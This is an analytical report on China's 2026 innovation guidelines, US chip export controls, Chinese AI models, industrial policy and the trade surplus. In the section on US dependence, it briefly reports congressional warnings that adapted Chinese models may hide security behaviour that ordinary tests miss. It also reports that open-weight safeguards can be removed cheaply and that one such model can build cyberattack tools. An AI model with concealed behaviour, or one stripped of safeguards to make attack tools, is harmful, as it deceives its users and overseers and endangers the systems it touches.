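Basic research has grown from 4.8 per cent of China's research spending in 2012, but its share is still about half the American share of roughly 15 per cent. Companies carry out 77.4 per cent of all research in China, almost the same proportion as in the United States, so the gap Murphy describes between laboratory and company is more likely to be about the kind of work companies do than how much they spend overall. Most of their money goes into developing products. By Liu's figures, universities and state institutes accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the growth in basic research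 in 2025.

### Can the state direct invention?

Critics often argue that programmes like these are better suited to catching up than to inventing. In 1962 Chinese physicists knew that an atomic bomb was possible because other countries had built them. Planners could divide the work into parts, give each part to an institute and check whether it was done. They can do much the same for an advanced machine tool that a foreign company already sells, because the company's catalogue lists the precision that a Chinese copy has to match.

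It is not yet clear which kind of quantum computer will work best on a large scale. Some groups build qubits from superconducting circuits, others from trapped ions or particles of light. If a commission put most of the country's best physicists to work on one approach, they could make efficient progress and still end up with the wrong machine. Ten separate teams would waste some effort on duplication, but one of them might choose the right approach. Duplication is often worth funding in early research, even though it is usually wasteful in factories, where the guidelines condemn it.

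The argument has limits. A state can set a broad goal and still get an invention if it leaves researchers room to find their own way, as the American defence department did when it paid for the network that became the internet. Catching up is not assured either. Schaefer thinks advanced chipmaking in China is now an engineering problem, and that the state can do little more to speed up the research.

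The guidelines take account of this objection. Measure 1 supports free exploration alongside organised research, and measure 8 calls for pursuing several technical routes in future industries. The revised regulations of the National Natural Science Foundation also allow special application and review procedures for highly original projects, which tend to score poorly in ordinary review because they look unlikely to work.

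Changes to scientists' careers may do more than any of this. A young physicist who needs papers and prizes for promotion will choose a problem that yields results within two or three years. Measure 19 should make papers and prizes count for less. Under the same measure, employers are not to set pay simply by "hats", the honorary talent titles that have often decided a Chinese scientist's salary. Under Measure 3, universities and institutes are to get a pay system that combines incentives with security. Researchers need that security to spend six years on a problem that may have no solution.

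Other instructions have the opposite effect, including the practical test for finished projects in measure 5. According to Xinhua, the October Opinions make cooperation with industry and the commercial use of research an important part of evaluating research universities, institutes and individual scientists. This is better than counting papers for an engineer working on bearings, but for someone studying an unfamiliar kind of qubit it replaces one short-term test with another that is probably harder to pass. Officials could avoid the problem by exempting basic research from the commercial criteria, but neither the guidelines nor the Xinhua summary mentions such an exemption.

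The plan looks better suited to developing technologies that other countries already have than to inventing new ones, because both the funding and the rules favour work with a clear practical use. That choice is defensible for a country worried about losing its suppliers, but the rapid growth of basic research spending suggests that the leadership does not think such work is enough.

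## How much does rivalry with the United States matter?

The United States is the foreign supplier that worries Chinese planners most, but the full text of the October guidelines, as Xinhua published it, never mentions the country. The text also has none of the usual words for chips, semiconductors or integrated circuits, and it omits *zili ziqiang* (自立自强), the Party's standard phrase for technological self-reliance. It covers chips only under wider headings, such as "new-generation information technology" in measure 7 and computing power in measure 10. The closest it gets to the subject is a line in the preamble about balancing "autonomy and openness".

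The NDRC official spoke more plainly in the interview that Beijing News published, arguing that China can guarantee its economic and military security only if it controls core technologies itself. The official also wanted AI to run on Chinese-controlled hardware and basic software, and mentioned "great-power rivalry" as part of the background to the guidelines' energy policy.

A year earlier, the CPC Central Committee's recommendations for the five-year plan had made greater self-reliance a major objective and called rivalry between major countries "more intricate and intense than ever". The plan itself lists integrated circuits among its ten "new industries", as Ben Murphy notes in the DigiChina collection. The silence about rivalry in October 2026 was therefore not a change of policy.

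Diplomacy may explain some of it, since the guidelines came out between Xi's September and November summits with the American president, Donald Trump. The leadership had also seen the United States use Made in China 2025 as evidence in a trade case. But a simpler explanation is that the guidelines are instructions to Chinese officials, and the faults they are supposed to correct, such as copycat factories, have little to do with the United States.

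The same goes for most of the 19 measures. Without American export controls, the work on core technologies in measure 2 would be less urgent, and steering buyers towards untried Chinese machines would be harder to justify. But China would still want better seeds, cleaner power and scientists who don't have to chase papers and prizes. The rivalry mainly affects which technologies come first and how much the leadership will pay for them.

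### From ZTE to the H200

In April 2018 the United States barred American firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment that had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. Trump lifted the ban that July in return for a $1 billion fine, but Chinese leaders had seen how quickly a foreign government could close a large company.

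Huawei, a much bigger company, came next. In 2019 the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, which meant American firms needed a licence to supply it. In 2020 the department extended the restriction to chips that foreign factories make with American tools, and Huawei lost its most important chipmaker, Taiwan's TSMC.

In October 2022 the department went beyond single companies and restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. A year later it extended the chip rules to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In December 2024 it also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips need.

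Since then the United States has both tightened and loosened its export controls. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful AI chip but not the company's best. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, issued its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, under which officials consider such sales case by case instead of presuming that they should refuse.

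China had meanwhile found a countermeasure in rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, missiles and factory machines. It refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them, and some foreign carmakers had to halt production lines. That October it announced much wider controls, which would have applied even to some goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese material.

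Trump and Xi agreed on a truce three weeks later. China suspended the October controls for a year, and the United States suspended, until 9 November 2026, a rule that would have extended its restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates (Bureau of Industry and Security, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2025). Years of Chinese protests had achieved nothing comparable, so Beijing had good reason to conclude that the ability to cut off other countries' supplies was as useful as self-sufficiency.

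### Where the rules stood in late 2026

On 9 November 2026 China extended its side of the trade truce by only two months, to 10 January 2027. According to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026), a Reuters report, an additional 24 per cent Chinese tariff on American goods stays suspended, a 10 per cent tariff remains in force, and waivers of export controls on certain critical minerals continue. The two governments have also proposed $60 billion of reciprocal tariff cuts but have not settled the details.

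A week later Washington tightened its chip controls again. Chinese companies had been getting round the limits mainly by buying chips through subsidiaries abroad and renting them in foreign data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance on 31 May telling exporters that they needed licences to supply Chinese-owned firms anywhere in the world. By then the overseas subsidiaries may have bought hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, according to a report cited by Tom's Hardware (2026).

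The November rule covers rented computing power. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. A Chinese start-up can still rent a few hundred, but a laboratory that wants tens of thousands to train a leading model cannot rent them unless the exporter has a licence. Linked data centres count as one, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by dividing a large order among them.

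The rule also adds licence requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary saw a high risk that buyers would pass chips on (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access. The research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to a news summary by AIAIAI.FYI (2026, *SemiAnalysis*).

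The administration was divided over this policy. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) describes disagreements over how to regulate Nvidia's foreign sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, a job the Bureau would normally do itself.

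It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. They held hands and embraced, but the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the meeting produced no new agreement on tariffs or rare earths. Analysts in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (AsiaOne, 2026), another Reuters story, judged that Trump had gained little from three summits in a year while Xi's position had improved.

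The truce covers tariffs and minerals but does not stop new chip controls. The dates slightly favour China, because its mineral waivers run out five weeks before the American deadline for data centres. Beijing can threaten to let the waivers lapse while Washington is still deciding on licences.

### How self-sufficient is China?

The share of its chips that a country makes itself is a poor guide to how good those chips are or whether it has enough of them. For 2025, the research firm Bernstein projected Chinese demand for AI chips of nearly $40 billion and domestic supply of $16 billion, according to Liu, which gives a domestic share of 40 per cent. If imports then fell by half and Chinese output stayed the same, the share would rise to 57 per cent, but Chinese buyers would have 30 per cent fewer chips. Bernstein forecasts a share of 55 per cent for 2027. It expects Chinese output to grow,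 but falling imports alone could raise the share that far.

China's position also differs a great deal from one layer of the industry to the next.

| Layer | What China supplies | Compared with the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Huawei, Cambricon and others design AI chips for the home market | Capable, but limited by foreign design software and by what Chinese factories can make |
| Chipmaking | Many older chips; SMIC makes advanced ones for Huawei | In late 2025 SMIC was in the 5-to-7-nanometre class as TSMC began mass production at 2 |
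| Lithography tools | Machines for older chips | Only the Dutch firm ASML sells extreme ultraviolet machines, and it may not sell them to China |
| Memory | CXMT had about 4 per cent of world sales of working memory (DRAM) in mid-2025 | Behind South Korean makers in high-bandwidth memory |
| AI accelerators | About 40 per cent of Chinese demand in 2025, by value | Weaker than Nvidia's best; Huawei compensates by linking more of them |
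| AI models | Enough for the whole home market | Roughly half a year behind the best American models |

The "nanometre" figures are names for generations of chipmaking, and smaller figures refer to newer generations. China's chipmaking is weakest in lithography, which uses light to print a chip's circuits. Machines that use extreme ultraviolet light can print the finest lines in one exposure, but SMIC has to use older machines and expose the finest layers several times.

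Exposing each layer of a chip several times reduces the share of chips that work. Suppose a chip has ten very fine layers and each exposure succeeds 99 per cent of the time. About 90 per cent of the chips work with one exposure per layer, but only 67 per cent work with four, and each chip takes much more machine time. A subsidy can cover the financial loss on the ruined chips but cannot replace them. By the end of 2025 a laboratory in Shenzhen had reportedly built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine that produced the right light but had not yet made a working chip.

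Even a good Chinese designer cannot easily have TSMC make its advanced chips, because American rules presume that any advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted AI chip. The November rule leaves factories fewer ways to show otherwise. Design skill therefore helps China less than it would help a country with free access to foreign factories.

IFP (2026), an American think tank, calculated in March that the January rule could allow sales of up to one million accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models. Nearly all of them would be H200s. Together they would provide about four times the computing power of all the AI chips that China could make in 2026, which means Chinese output that year would be equivalent to about 250,000 H200s.

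Restricted chips have probably filled much of the gap. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI. If each chip uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is around a million chips, or about four years of Chinese production at the 2026 rate. This conversion is rough and relies on one firm's figure, so it could easily be off by a third, but it suggests that much of China's AI computing power still comes from American chips.

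Of the layers of AI technology, China is strongest in models. In a November report with the Select Committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) wrote that people could no longer assume Chinese models were six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. The report's main example is a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. In September an American developer found that this model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that its maker had five months earlier considered too dangerous to release.

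But a five-month lag is almost as long as the one the committees said had disappeared. Their point about access is more convincing. Zhipu's model is open-weight, so anyone can download its numerical parameters and remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

Good models don't prove that China is self-sufficient either, because Chinese developers have relied heavily on Nvidia chips to train them. According to the committees, federal investigators also found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and copy their abilities. If that is right, some of China's success depends on American models and would be harder to repeat if American companies got better at detecting such accounts.

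### Do controls slow China down or speed it up?

Chinese companies work hard to get round the controls, which is the best evidence that the controls hurt. A company that could buy an equally good chip from Huawei would not need to set up a Malaysian subsidiary or rent a data centre in another country. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

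Kendra Schaefer, writing for DigiChina, thinks US chip controls are behind the five-year plan's efforts to get more work out of existing hardware. She puts China's cloud utilisation rate at about 28 per cent, compared with roughly 60 per cent in the United States. A government with plenty of chips would have less reason to raise that rate. Using the hardware better would also soften the effect of the controls, and it would help China even if Washington dropped them.

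Critics reply that the controls give Chinese suppliers customers, which subsidies could not easily buy. AI companies are reluctant to leave Nvidia because their engineers know its software. When they cannot get Nvidia's chips, they have to try Huawei's, rewrite their programs and report the faults, which helps Huawei improve the next version. Liu reports that American restrictions raised sales of Huawei's Ascend chips and of chips from Cambricon and Moore Threads. The November rule could add to this effect. SemiAnalysis thinks it may lead Chinese laboratories to do more of their training in China.

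China's ambition predates the controls, since Made in China 2025 came three years before the ZTE ban, but the controls made it more urgent. Paul Triolo points out in the same collection that the previous five-year plan, drafted before most of the chip controls, treated semiconductors as one part of industrial upgrading. The current plan puts much more weight on removing bottlenecks and aims for a whole set of Chinese processors, software and data services that work together.

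If a shortage of American chips drives substitution, as the critics argue, a supply of them should slow it. The loosening of January 2026 partly tested this. But according to the market-news site investingLive (2026), by the end of May Nvidia had delivered none of its H200s to the ten or so Chinese firms that Washington had cleared to buy them, because Chinese regulators had not given approval. In February the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concluded that the looser policy did not appear to alter China's push to build its own AI technology.

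By then, Beijing itself was protecting Chinese chipmakers from American competition. This weakens both of the usual policy arguments in Washington. Selling China more chips will not make it dependent again if its regulators refuse them. China's resolve is also already firm, so banning more chips will do little to strengthen it.

The regulators' refusal also gives an idea of how much the leadership will give up for self-reliance. If IFP's upper estimate is right and the refusal lasted all year, Chinese laboratories went without four times as much computing power as China could make, a very large sacrifice for an industry in which computing power matters so much.

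The controls have probably slowed Chinese AI more than they have helped it so far, because they caused an immediate shortage and substitutes take years to develop. Their effect also depends on what Washington restricts. A ban on chips gives Chinese chipmakers more customers, whereas a ban on chipmaking tools limits how many chips they can make. The case for controls is therefore strongest for lithography machines, where a Chinese substitute is still far off, and weakest for products that China can nearly match. A working Chinese extreme ultraviolet lithography machine would change this judgement more than any new AI model.

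### Can China be open and self-reliant?

Under Measure 17 of the guidelines, provinces are to use free-trade zones to attract foreign "advanced production factors", a term that covers capital, technology, skilled people and data. China is to build science parks and laboratories with other countries, including members of its Belt and Road investment programme, and to lead or join large international research projects. It is also to invite foreign venture capital firms and international standards bodies to set up in the country.

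Standards bodies matter commercially. If Chinese companies help to write the standard for 6G mobile networks, every maker of 6G phones may have to pay those companies to use their patents.

US restrictions are part of the obstacle to foreign venture capital in China. Since January 2025 the US Treasury has banned some American investments in Chinese advanced chips, quantum technology and AI, and it requires investors to report others. American funds therefore can't accept China's invitation to invest in several of the fields where the guidelines put the most emphasis on patient capital, though investors from Europe or the Gulf still can.

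China could open up on data by itself. Chinese law requires a government security assessment before a company sends "important" data abroad. A foreign drug company that runs a trial in Shanghai, for instance, may have to wait before its scientists at home can analyse the results. The guidelines call for a system that is efficient, convenient and secure. Efficiency and convenience would help the drug company, but whether it gets them depends on how officials interpret "secure".

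The NDRC official denied that openness and self-reliance conflict. China's economy and science had advanced under open conditions for more than forty years, the official said, and self-reliance would require even more openness. This is reasonable up to a point, since a country can buy ordinary machines and share research while it develops its own supply of the few things other countries might withhold.

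With chips, however, the two aims clash, as Beijing showed when it held up the H200. Mei Danowski, a cybersecurity analyst who writes for DigiChina, notes that the five-year plan promotes "secure and reliable" digital products partly to reduce dependence on foreign ones. A foreign software company in China may well conclude that it is welcome only until a local rival is good enough. Measure 17 offers more to foreign investors than to foreign suppliers, because a fund can make money from a Chinese company that replaces imports, while a supplier loses sales to that company.

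### America's own worry about dependence

Some American politicians now have a similar fear of dependence on China. The House committees began their investigation in April 2026 with letters to American companies. One question was whether American firms had to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The two Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, concluded that American developers did not yet match the price, performance and flexibility of Chinese open-weight models.

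IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb and the food delivery company DoorDash both use Chinese models, though neither has paid a Chinese developer. Airbnb uses them for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one of them, which is part of a larger system, could take six months.

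The chairmen compare this to Huawei and ZTE, whose cheap equipment small American phone companies kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012. Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a Chinese developer cannot switch off a model that Airbnb has already downloaded, or see the data the model processes on Airbnb's servers. But the developer can withhold the next version. The committees say that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models.

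Hidden behaviour is a more serious concern. The committees warn that ordinary tests may not reveal security differences between Chinese models and others, and companies can rename and adapt a model until its users no longer know where it came from.

Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, believes China is deliberately trying to make other countries dependent on it. The committees note that the State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", which supports this view. But American controls may have encouraged the strategy. A Chinese company that lacks the chips to serve customers around the world can still win users by letting them run its models on their own chips.

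*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes a report whose 12 recommendations include a national effort to build American open-weight models and a ban on Chinese ones in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. By adopting these measures, Washington would be supporting domestic suppliers because a foreign product is too good and too cheap, which is roughly what it accuses Beijing of doing. In the DigiChina collection, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute also finds a resemblance between the two countries' AI plans, although he expects the Chinese state to intervene much more.

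Chinese state media had dismissed the investigation months before the report came out. When the committees asked DoorDash for documents, experts cited in Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026) called the request politically motivated and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The warning about costs is fair, but Chinese regulators also raise costs for Chinese laboratories by making them wait for Nvidia's chips.

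## What do the guidelines ask of manufacturing?

Measure 6 of the guidelines covers traditional industries, measure 7 covers emerging ones and measure 8 covers future ones. Ren Zhongbao, a deputy head of the NDRC's innovation department, told reporters on 20 October 2026 that traditional industries still produce 80 per cent of China's manufacturing value added (the value of what factories sell minus the cost of materials, parts and energy).

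### Old, emerging and future industries

| | Traditional | Emerging | Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Steel, chemicals, textiles, ships | Electric cars, robots, new materials | Fusion, brain-computer interfaces, 6G |
| Task | Upgrade and keep their place in world production | Become new pillars of the economy | Find out which technologies and businesses work |
| Means | Standards, new equipment, tax relief | Regional clusters that divide up the work | Several technical routes, shared risk |

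Traditional industries come first because they provide about 80 per cent of manufacturing jobs and output, and because newer industries depend on them. Qin noted in *Two Sessions*, a report for Caixin, that the premier's March 2026 work report moved them to the top of the list, ahead of the emerging industries that used to be there. Ren added that electric cars and advanced machinery grew out of traditional industries. A new car company, for example, needs steel, glass, tyres and people who already know how to press a door panel.

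Measure 6 names eight industries, from mining and metallurgy to textiles and construction, and calls for all of them to strengthen their position in the global division of labour, according to the full text from Xinhua. This is an ambitious goal. Japan and South Korea let most of their textile work move to poorer countries as they took up cars and electronics, but China's leaders want to lead in new industries while keeping the old ones. One of their tools is national standards. For example, a tighter limit on energy use per tonne forces mills to renew their equipment or close, without officials having to choose which mills to help.

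A "pillar" industry is one large enough for the country's growth, jobs and tax revenue to depend on it, as they once did on property. Measure 7 relies on clusters, in which suppliers, customers and laboratories work close together, and on dividing the production of a single product between provinces. One province might make motors, another batteries and a third the finished cars. Companies are to lead this cooperation, and the rich eastern provinces are to help those inland and in the northeast develop. This is a sensible approach when every province wants a complete car industry, but a governor who agrees to make only motors gives up the tax revenue and prestige of a car plant, and measure 7 includes no compensation for that loss.

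In future industries, nobody knows yet what will sell or, as with qubits, which technical route will work. Brain-computer interfaces, for instance, can use electrodes implanted in the brain, which pick up clear signals, or electrodes in a cap, which need no surgery. Measure 8 calls for trying several routes while also working on uses, business models and market rules.

It also calls for investors to share the risk but gives no formula. Suppose a public fund and private investors each put 50 million yuan into a company that fails, and they recover 40 million. If they split the loss equally, each side gets 20 million back. If the public fund has agreed to absorb the first 50 million of losses, the private investors get the whole 40 million. The second arrangement would attract more private money, but those investors would have less reason to choose companies carefully.

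### Replacing a steel furnace

China made about 960 million tonnes of crude steel in 2025, more than half the world's output. The principle of building the new before removing the old has a fairly exact meaning in this industry because the government controls capacity. Under national rules from 2021, a company that wants a new furnace must retire old capacity, and in the most polluted regions it must retire at least 1.5 tonnes for each new tonne. The company can run the old furnace during construction but must dismantle it before the new one starts production. Workers and customers face only a short gap, and the country ends up with less capacity. The National Development and Reform Commission included such reductions and replacements in its account of 2025.

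According to the same report, the central government provided 200 billion yuan for equipment upgrades across the economy in 2025, which the NDRC credits with "driving" over 1 trillion yuan of investment. That estimate is generous, since many owners would have replaced worn-out machines anyway. The government set aside another 200 billion yuan for 2026, and the central bank has since raised its quota for cheap upgrade loans to 1.2 trillion.

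Purchases of equipment rose by 8.9 per cent from January to October 2026, Xinhua reported, although total fixed investment fell by 8.1 per cent and investment in manufacturing by 2.9 per cent. Companies were putting less money into buildings and more into machines, which is roughly what one would expect from upgrading. Chinese factories made 773,000 industrial robots in 2025, 28 per cent more than the year before, though some were exported.

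It is hard to decide when new equipment is ready to replace the old. Planners wanted electric furnaces, which melt scrap and burn far less coal, to make more than 15 per cent of China's steel by 2025, but their share stayed at about a tenth. A province that wants to keep an old blast furnace can always say that its replacement isn't stable yet. It can also use the closing part of the guidelines, which forbids officials to let industry "hollow out", as an excuse.

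### Green rules and the power supply

Measures 11 to 13 apply to all three groups of industries. Measure 11 covers zero-carbon factories and industrial parks, recycling, and incentives for people to buy green products. Measure 12 deals with prices and limits. Under it, the state is to control total carbon emissions as well as emissions per unit of output, a change that matters a great deal to heavy industry.

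If a steel mill cuts its emissions by 10 per cent, from 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel to 1.8, but raises its output from 10 million tonnes to 12 million, its total emissions rise from 20 million tonnes to 21.6 million. The mill would fail the new kind of test, which is based on total emissions, even though it would have passed the old kind, which was based on emissions per tonne.

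The guidelines rely mainly on the national carbon market to cut emissions. Companies in this market need an allowance for each tonne they emit. It began with power plants and added steel, cement and aluminium in 2025. The guidelines would extend it further and change how the government hands out allowances. Exporters have a reason to accept this, because since January 2026 the European Union has charged importers for the carbon emitted in making steel and some other materials, minus any carbon price already paid in the country of origin. A higher Chinese carbon price would reduce that charge and keep some of the money in China.

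Measure 13 covers energy, including nuclear power and a grid that can run largely on renewables. The government's energy plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for generating capacity to grow from 3,890 gigawatts to 5,400, with wind and solar making up more than half. Non-fossil sources, which include dams and nuclear plants, are to produce half of all electricity by 2030.

In explaining the guidelines, the NDRC official said China should produce a larger share of the energy it uses. Data centres, chip factories, AI and electric cars will all need more power, the official said, while conflicts disrupt energy markets and governments use energy as a weapon.

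The argument fits electric cars much better than computing, because electric cars replace imported oil and data centres do not. The cars run on electricity that China generates mostly from its own coal, water, wind and sun. Replacing oil is valuable in a year when war in the Middle East has disrupted shipments.

AI does not yet use much of China's electricity either. The industry ministry put the country's AI computing capacity at 1,882 exaflops in March 2026, equivalent to about 1.9 million Nvidia H200 chips. At 1.5 kilowatts each, those chips would draw around 3 gigawatts. Even if China's older chips need three times as much power, the total would be under 1 per cent of the roughly 1,200 gigawatts the country uses on average.

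The main problem is matching electricity supply to demand in place and time. The best wind and sunshine are in the west, but most customers are in the east. The NDRC therefore steers data centres towards eight national hubs in regions rich in renewable power, and new large ones must in principle be built in the clusters around these hubs. Matching supply to demand in time is harder. If solar panels average 15 per cent of their full output over a year, a data centre that draws 100 megawatts day and night needs about 670 megawatts of panels, plus batteries or another source of power after dark.

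### High-tech manufacturing

The statistics bureau publishes a monthly growth rate for "high-tech manufacturing", which officials often cite as evidence of new quality productive forces.

| Growth on a year earlier, per cent | August 2026 | October 2026 | January–October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-tech manufacturing, value added | 16.7 | 17.6 | 14.6 |
| All industry, value added | 5.2 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
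| Industrial robots, output | 34.6 | 26.0 | – |

The August rates are those that Tao and Ma reported, and most of the later ones come from 国家统计局 (2026), the statistics bureau itself.

The bureau calls an industry high-tech if its companies spend heavily on research relative to their revenue. Six groups qualify: medicines, aircraft and spacecraft, electronics and communications equipment, computers and office machines, medical and measuring instruments, and certain chemicals for recording and imaging. The category excludes ships, machine tools, solar panels and cars, even electric ones, although it includes electric cars' lithium batteries. Because the bureau classifies whole industries, it counts a plant that assembles phones from purchased parts as high-tech, but not a steel mill run by AI. The figures also omit companies with annual revenue below 20 million yuan, or about $3 million, as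 Xinhua's *China's high-tech manufacturing powers October industrial growth* (2026) explains.

High-tech manufacturing made up 16.3 per cent of industrial value added in 2024. Its growth since then suggests a share of about 17 per cent in 2025 and 18 per cent now. With a weight of 17 per cent and growth of 17.6 per cent, the sector contributed 3 points of October's 4.8 per cent industrial growth, well over half. The rest of industry grew by only about 2 per cent.

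October's rate was the fastest in nearly five years, according to a commentary by Sun Xiao, the bureau's chief industrial statistician, in 中金在线's *国家统计局工业司首席统计师孙晓解读2026年10月份工业生产数据* (2026). Value added rose by 46.8 per cent among makers of specialised equipment for the electronics industry and 44.7 per cent among makers of computer peripherals. Much of this growth comes from the worldwide rush to build AI data centres. The guidelines were only weeks old and can hardly have contributed.

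Sun also said that equipment manufacturing, a broader category that includes cars, ships and machinery, grew by 10.6 per cent in October and made up 37.9 per cent of industry in the first ten months. All eight of its branches grew, and Sun gave the rate for each except the car industry.

### Who buys it all?

Household consumption is about 40 per cent of China's GDP, compared with a world average of around 55 per cent. Foreign critics say that China therefore makes far more than its own people can buy and leaves other countries to absorb the rest. The statistics bureau agrees with the first claim, and in its October release it called the imbalance between strong supply and weak demand at home "still fairly prominent".

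An accounting identity links consumption and exports. A country's output equals the sum of household consumption, government consumption, investment and net exports. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which households take 40, government 17 and investment 40. Net exports are then 3. If investment falls to 38 and output stays at 100, net exports must rise to 5 unless households or the government buy more.

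Something like this is happening in China. Earlier investment built the factories, and critics usually blame too much investment. But total investment is now falling quickly, and household spending has not made up for the decline. Retail sales of goods grew by just 0.9 per cent in the first ten months of 2026. Even in 2025, when investment was stronger, the NDRC's figures imply that net exports supplied about a third of economic growth.

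China's trade surplus for January to October 2026 was $1.04 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *China's trade surplus soars past $1 trillion as AI boom powers exports* (2026), a Reuters report. It passed $1 trillion a month earlier than in 2025. In ABC News' *China's trade surplus surpasses $1 trillion for a 2nd straight year* (2026), Alicia García-Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, blamed overcapacity, excess saving and weak demand at home, and called the situation unsustainable.

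Governments have responded mostly with tariffs, above all on cars. The United States imposed a 100 per cent tariff on Chinese electric cars in 2024. The European Union, after an investigation into subsidies, added duties of up to 35.3 per cent to its usual 10 per cent. Mexico raised its car tariff to 50 per cent in January 2026 for countries without a trade agreement, and Brazil has been raising its tariff on electric cars in steps to 35 per cent. The IMF recommends that China spend more on pensions, health care and other support so that households need to save less, and that it reduce support for favoured industries.

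### China's reply

Chinese officials deny that they want a bigger surplus and say they want more balanced trade. Experts cited in Chen's *China's foreign trade surges 31.2% in October* (2026) say that China's manufacturing creates new demand and business for its partners. Officials can also point to imports, which grew by 23.6 per cent in yuan in the first ten months of 2026, while exports grew by 17.6 per cent (Global Times, *China's foreign trade rises 20% in first 10 months of 2026*, 2026). But exports started from a much higher level, so the surplus still grew by about 4 per cent in yuan.

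Their main economic argument is comparative advantage, the principle that countries gain when each specialises in what it makes relatively cheaply. On this view, China should be as free to export batteries as Germany is to export cars and the United States soya beans. This is a good defence of any particular export, but it does not explain why a country sells so much more than it buys, which depends on how much it saves and invests. The argument is also hard to reconcile with measure 6. Under comparative advantage, a country that moves into chips and electric cars should expect to buy more of its textiles and simple goods from poorer countries, but China wants to strengthen its position in those too. A more charitable reading is that China plans to keep only the better-paid parts of the old industries, though the text doesn't name any part that it would give up.

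Chips best support China's case. Their export value rose by 137.1 per cent in October, while the number of chips produced rose by only 21.9 per cent. Higher prices probably explain much of the difference, and they are a sign that foreign customers want more chips than they can get. Industrial profits rose by 15.5 per cent in the first nine months, which does not suggest a general glut either.

Officials also argue that cheap Chinese goods help the world to cut emissions. The NDRC official cited falls of 89 per cent in the cost of solar power and 71 per cent in the cost of onshore wind between 2010 and 2025. The argument is hard to dispute for solar panels, because a sunny country with no panel factories gets cheaper, cleaner electricity and loses very little.

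### Electric cars as a test

Cars are a tougher test because the countries that buy them often make them too.

Chinese companies have a cost advantage in electric cars. In Paris in April 2024, the commerce minister, Wang Wentao, attributed it to innovation and complete supply chains rather than subsidies. The European investigation found subsidies, but it set the extra duty for BYD, the largest maker, at 17 per cent. If a Chinese car sells for €25,000 and a similar European one for €35,000, that duty raises the Chinese price to €29,250, still well below the European price. Subsidies on the scale the investigators measured therefore can't account for the whole gap.

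The recent surge in car exports owes more to a shrinking home market than to efficiency, since Chinese factories did not become a third more efficient in a year. In October 2026 the value of China's car exports rose by 37.6 per cent to $19.69 billion, while car sales at home fell for the twelfth month in a row. Some of that fall came because buyers had brought purchases forward to 2025, when the state spent 300 billion yuan on trade-ins of cars and other consumer goods and had not yet halved a tax exemption for electric cars. This is a weak defence of China, however, because it means that part of the earlier demand at home depended on subsidies.

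The climate argument is also weaker for cars than for solar panels, because cheap petrol cars do not help the climate. In 2024 fewer than a quarter of the vehicles China exported were electric or plug-in hybrid, though that share has risen since. As Chinese drivers switched to electric cars, makers of petrol cars had spare capacity and sold abroad instead.

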